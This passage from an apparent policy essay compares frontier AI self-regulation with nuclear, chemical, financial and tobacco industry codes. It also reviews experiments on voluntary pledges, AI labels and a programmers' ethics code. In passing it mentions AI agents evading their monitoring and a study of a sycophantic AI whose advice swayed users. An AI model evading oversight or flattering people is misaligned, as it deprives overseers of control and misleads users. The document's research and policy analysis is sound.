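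|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 1,500, of which 130–160 joined | A few dozen | More than 3,000 | Six large ones | A handful of leading developers |
| Shared reputation | Strong after Bhopal | Very strong after Three Mile Island | Moderate | Strong | Partial |
| Can outsiders measure the harm? | Yes, for emissions | Yes, through reported faults | Partly, through trades and complaints | Yes, but only after decades | Rarely |
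| Regulator | Environmental agency | NRC | SEC | None with power over the product | The EU and some states; no general American licensing |

Frontier AI looks most like nuclear power in its number of companies. Companies in a small group can learn one another's weaknesses, and one that lags behind cannot go unnoticed among hundreds of members, as it could in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program. But the tobacco companies, also a small group, used the same advantage to keep their members quiet.

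For most of INPO's early history, nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories, often as regulated monopolies, so an operator lost nothing by teaching another how to run a reactor. King and Lenox list reduced competition among the reasons for INPO's success. AI developers, by contrast, compete for the same customers and staff, and the methods that make a model behave reliably also make it a better product. Developers may share warnings about attacks, as the Forum's members do, but hold back the methods that would help a rival most.

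Even direct competitors can share a reputation. Barnett and King cite a study in which a recall by one drug company reduced the value of 50 competitors' shares by 1%. In the car industry, a recall by Ford or Chrysler cost General Motors more than it cost the company that recalled its cars. The same could happen after a serious AI accident. Nash found that American trade associations adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government thought untrustworthy, out of control or inherently unsafe. AI arguably meets that description already. But no AI accident has yet convinced every developer that a competitor's failure could close its own business, as Three Mile Island convinced nuclear operators.

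AI differs most from the chemical industry in what outsiders can measure. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care without the industry's help because the law required every plant, member or not, to report its emissions in the same units. They warned that such a study "would be almost impossible" in many industries. No such register exists for AI. The severe harms that frontier frameworks cover are also rare, so a company with weak safeguards may go years without causing one.

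The nuclear industry had the same difficulty with meltdowns and counted smaller faults instead, such as unplanned shutdowns. AI developers could count attacks that got past their safeguards, unauthorised access to model weights, and cases where an AI agent evaded its monitoring. The incident reports that California now requires could start a register if the state published the totals in a consistent form. Such figures would make even a voluntary code easier to judge, and researchers could compare companies that signed it with those that did not.

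The accident findings from Responsible Care give some reason for optimism about the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. A stolen model or a widely used jailbreak harms the developer as well as the public, so members have their own reason to act on a warning. Discrimination by a customer's hiring software, or the slow loss of jobs, harms the developer much less, just as routine emissions did little harm to the chemical companies. The chemical industry's record suggests voluntary cooperation will do less about harms of that kind.

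The Standards Authority planned for AI would copy FINRA's funding model but not the government oversight that forced the 1996 reform. Among these industries, the closest precedent for the "cartel" Aidan Gomez complains about is the Nasdaq dealers, who kept spreads wide and whose own association did not stop them.

Dean Ball's 2025 plan for government-authorised private regulators is closer to the successful cases. Its protection from lawsuits would make AI developers better off staying members than leaving, much as insurance did for INPO's members. But the plan would let developers choose among several regulators, a choice nuclear operators did not have.

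Lina Khan's description of self-regulation by big technology companies as "a proven failure" fits the tobacco industry and the chemical industry's record on pollution, but not nuclear power or the chemical industry's record on accidents. American frontier developers have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. If these auditors test the models and the regulator sees the results, they would be closer to INPO's inspectors. If they certify that a company has followed its own framework, they would be closer to Responsible Care's auditors, and the chemical studies give little reason to expect safer models.

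American law may also limit how much power a private AI authority can have. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably cannot expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because the Constitution restricts giving government power to private bodies. An AI authority with compulsory membership would therefore need a government agency to oversee it. If membership were voluntary, a developer facing a penalty could leave, as Lorillard did in 1966.

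## Experiments on pledges, codes and public support for regulation

Chemical companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, so researchers had to estimate what members would have done without it. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign who reads a text, so a reliable difference between readers and non-readers must come from the text. Political scientists have run such experiments to test whether a company's voluntary promise reduces public support for a law, and software researchers have run them to test whether a code of ethics changes what programmers say they would do. Neither group measured what a company does after its wording changes.

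### Modest promises and the demand for a law

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) argued in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* that companies can use modest voluntary rules to head off stricter public ones. In their experiments, voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes, in which companies agree to limit the damage they do. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules.

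The result for activists and officials is more surprising than the result for voters, who may not know how little a promise contains. Still, the programmes may not have fooled anyone, since an activist with limited time may sensibly focus instead on an industry that has promised nothing. Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, describe a similar hypothesis about the general public, that people want a new law less once they think companies are managing the problem adequately.

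The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined. No company can arrange that alone, but a trade association can try. Members that want to avoid a law have a reason to recruit even the most reluctant company, and one way to do so is to offer a weak text. In the earlier example of five companies with different ceilings, keeping all five required a text of strength 2.

Pre-emption harms the public only if the promise delivers too little to make up for the lost chance of a law. In a hypothetical case, a law would cut an industry's pollution by 50% and has a 60% chance of passing, so the expected cut is 30%. The companies then promise a 10% cut, and the law's chance falls to 50%. If they keep the promise, the expected cut is still 30%, because there is an even chance of a 50% cut from the law or a 10% cut from the promise. If they deliver only half of what they promised, the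 expected cut drops to 27.5%. Whether a pledge does harm depends partly on what companies do, which the experiments on public opinion did not measure.

### A Swiss referendum

In November 2018, a team led by Thomas Bernauer of ETH Zurich surveyed more than 3,000 Swiss citizens about the Responsible Business Initiative, a proposal due to go to a popular vote. It would have made companies based in Switzerland liable in Swiss courts for damage to people and the environment abroad. According to *What does the public think about corporate responsibility?* (2019), 60% said they would vote for the initiative and 18% against it. The team also gave randomly chosen groups different arguments. When the companies were taking strong voluntary measures, the predicted yes vote fell by about five to ten percentage points, to between 50% and 55%.

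*Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer, 2021) reports a survey experiment on the same referendum with 1,564 people. Support for state intervention again started at about 60%. Corporate self-regulation reduced it, but only credible initiatives did so substantially. NRP 73's *Voluntary corporate environmental initiatives*, a summary of Bernauer's wider project, reports that voluntary measures can lower support for regulation if companies accept external audits and keep cooperating across sectors.

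Malhotra and colleagues found that modest programmes were enough to reduce public support for regulation, which seems to conflict with the Swiss result. But a promise can be both modest and credible if a company commits to very little and lets an outsider confirm that it has kept its word. A company that wants to avoid a law may therefore have good reason to accept an audit clause and resist a demanding target. Decoupling, by contrast, predicts that companies will resist the audit most.

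The referendum also shows how much survey answers can differ from votes. Swissinfo's *Strong support for responsible business initiative* reported 78% support in May 2020. In November 50.7% voted yes, and the initiative failed because most cantons voted no. The 27-point fall is several times larger than the effect in the experiment. Between the poll and the vote, the government and much of business campaigned hard against the initiative. Parliament had also prepared a milder law on reporting and due diligence that would take effect if the initiative failed, and voters may have found that law more reassuring than any company's promise.

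Still, an effect of five to ten points is large enough to matter in a vote that close. In most countries its influence is less direct, because public opinion changes the law only through politicians, who may ignore it.

### When critics attack the promise

*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022) tested what happens when someone accuses a company of exaggerating. In late 2019, 2,112 Swiss adults read about either plastic packaging in shops or emissions from imported cars. Some read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Others read about the industry's voluntary efforts, such as the retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes. The rest read about the same efforts and then a magazine-style article that dismissed them as a way to sell customers "a clear conscience".

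Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered belief in the voluntary measures by an average of 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. It also made people more sceptical that protecting the environment was in the companies' economic interest.

The accusation did not significantly increase support for strict regulation or compulsory reports. People who read it as well as the industry's promises were slightly more in favour of compulsory reports than people who read only the promises. The difference was 0.16 points, equivalent to 16 people in every hundred moving one step up the scale, and the evidence for it is weak.

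People on the left and people with strong environmental views supported government intervention less after reading the companies' promises. Reading the accusation did not raise their support compared with reading the neutral text. People on the right supported regulation more after reading the accusation, perhaps because their support was lower to begin with. Kolcava also suggests that support for regulating plastic was already so high that an accusation could add little.

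In this experiment, people could lose faith in the companies without demanding a law. Critics of ethics-washing in AI often assume that people will demand one once they see through a company's principles. Kolcava concludes that organised campaigns and petitions are a better check on companies than broad shifts in opinion. But each person read the texts once, with the accusation right after the promise. Years of broken promises, or a scandal that people remember, might have a different effect.

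A promise can also help regulators later, as the companies' own frameworks did in California. Experiments that measure opinion a minute after participants see a promise cannot detect an effect that takes two years and a change of legislature to appear.

### Labels and messages about AI

No one appears to have run the equivalent experiment with an AI company's safety pledge, in which some people read the pledge, others do not, and both groups are then asked about an AI law. Researchers have come close in several ways.

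Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic, lowered their support for regulation and raised their support for subsidies. Like the work of Malhotra and colleagues, this study tested how text affects public opinion, but its messages described what AI does and made no promise about how a company would behave.

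In an experiment in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), participants imagined working for a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest AI model had subjective experience. Some learned that the company had safeguards, some learned that it had none, and a control group learned nothing about them. Participants answered on a five-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. Among the public, learning that there were no safeguards moved the average answer about 0.74 points from the control group's, while learning that there were some moved it about 0.21 points the other way. People may assume that a company has safeguards unless they hear otherwise. If so, they learn much more from a report that a company lacks safeguards than from a pledge to have them.

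In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented proposals for AI rules. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either governments or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%. The gap between government and company authority was only about three percentage points. People in Brazil slightly preferred self-regulation by companies, and for AI in the workplace there was no clear preference across the seven countries.

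If these effects are additive, people would prefer a company-run scheme that put safety first to a government scheme that put innovation first. That would give companies a political reason to talk about safety in their joint texts, whether or not the texts require much.

Polls that ask the question directly find a much wider gap. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), American voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The institute is an advocacy group, which may have affected its choice of questions. The format probably matters too, because respondents comparing two whole proposals have to weigh the aim of each against who would have authority, while a poll can ask about authority alone.

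The same poll found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when respondents could choose standards as a milder alternative. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because people who wanted standards all along could say so only once they had the choice, but politicians and drafters also choose which options to offer.

Many Americans are already suspicious of the industry's motives. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43% thought AI companies' proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. This suspicion may not limit pre-emption, however. The Swiss experiment suggests that suspicion alone doesn't make people want a law, and Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology companies and support for regulating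 AI. A survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), found that the link depended on whether the analysis accounted for how risky people thought AI was.

Researchers have also tested how people respond to labels for AI. The worry about the word "trustworthy" is that it might win trust a system has not earned. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), people who read about "trustworthy" car AI were no more willing to accept it, and no more confident in it, than people who read about "reliable" car AI, though they thought it more benevolent. This fits the philosophers' distinction between trust and reliance, in which trust involves counting on someone's goodwill, but the result may come from the definition participants read, which said that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms".

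Other label studies disagree. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one experiment in which trust labels for AI raised users' trust and another in which they did not. One proposed explanation is that labels work best for moderately trustworthy systems and make less difference at either extreme. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews more studies and also finds mixed results, including evidence that seals on shopping websites raised customers' trust.

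Warnings have small effects too. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people used a flattering AI system with no label or one of three increasingly serious warnings. A warning that the system was sycophantic reduced moral trust in it by 0.18 standard deviations. At that effect size, a randomly chosen person who saw no label would trust the system more than a randomly chosen person who saw the warning about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The system's advice influenced the two groups to nearly the same degree, so a text can apparently change how people describe a product without much changing its effect on them.

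### A code of ethics for programmers

These experiments all studied the public. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) is the one experiment that bears on conduct inside companies, and it predates today's AI industry. It recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. The others read that the backbone was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computing, and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

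Participants then responded to 11 short scenarios by choosing one of two actions or "unsure". The researchers based most of the scenarios on dilemmas that programmers had posted online, such as how much user data to collect and whether to report a problem. Two resembled well-known scandals, in which Volkswagen's diesel cars used software to evade a test and a Waymo engineer took company data home.

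| Choice | Students with the code | Students without | Professionals with the code | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the test-evading software | 5 of 29 (17%) | 7 of 34 (21%) | 21 of 49 (43%) | 21 of 56 (38%) |
| Copy the data to a personal drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 (3%) | 5 of 49 (10%) | 6 of 56 (11%) |

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. Some students may not have read the code, so McNamara and colleagues looked separately at those who had opened the full text or spent at least thirty seconds on the page describing the company. They again found no significant difference.

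The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. By a rough calculation, with groups of 49 and 56 professionals, it could reliably detect an effect only if the code changed the decisions of at least 27 or so people in every hundred. If the code had changed ten in every hundred, a study this size would have detected the effect about one time in six. Participants also reported only what they would do, and it is easier to say you would refuse a manager than to do it.

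The comparison group also read an ethical text, though only a sentence long, so the experiment tested wording by comparing a detailed code with a general assurance of good standards. It found no sign that the detail helped. Because both groups read an ethical text, the experiment may have missed some benefit of having one at all. Neither text came with a penalty, an inspector or a colleague who might object, so the result does not show what happens when a precise rule has consequences.

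Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six in which people made fewer unethical decisions when a code was present, and two that found no significant effect, including the one whose method they copied. Codes may work better in some workplaces than others, or for some kinds of decisions.

One other finding seemed more promising. When asked whether they recognised any news stories, 19 of the students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of them had chosen to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Knowledge of the scandal wasn't randomly assigned, and students who follow such news may be more careful to begin with. But engineers may find it easier to apply the memory of a case that cost a company billions of dollars than a principle about avoiding harm.

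An AI laboratory could easily repeat the experiment by giving some of its engineers the company's safety framework and others a version with "may" in place of "must", then asking both groups whether they would release a model with a test still unfinished. This would test whether the softer verb changes what engineers say they would do.
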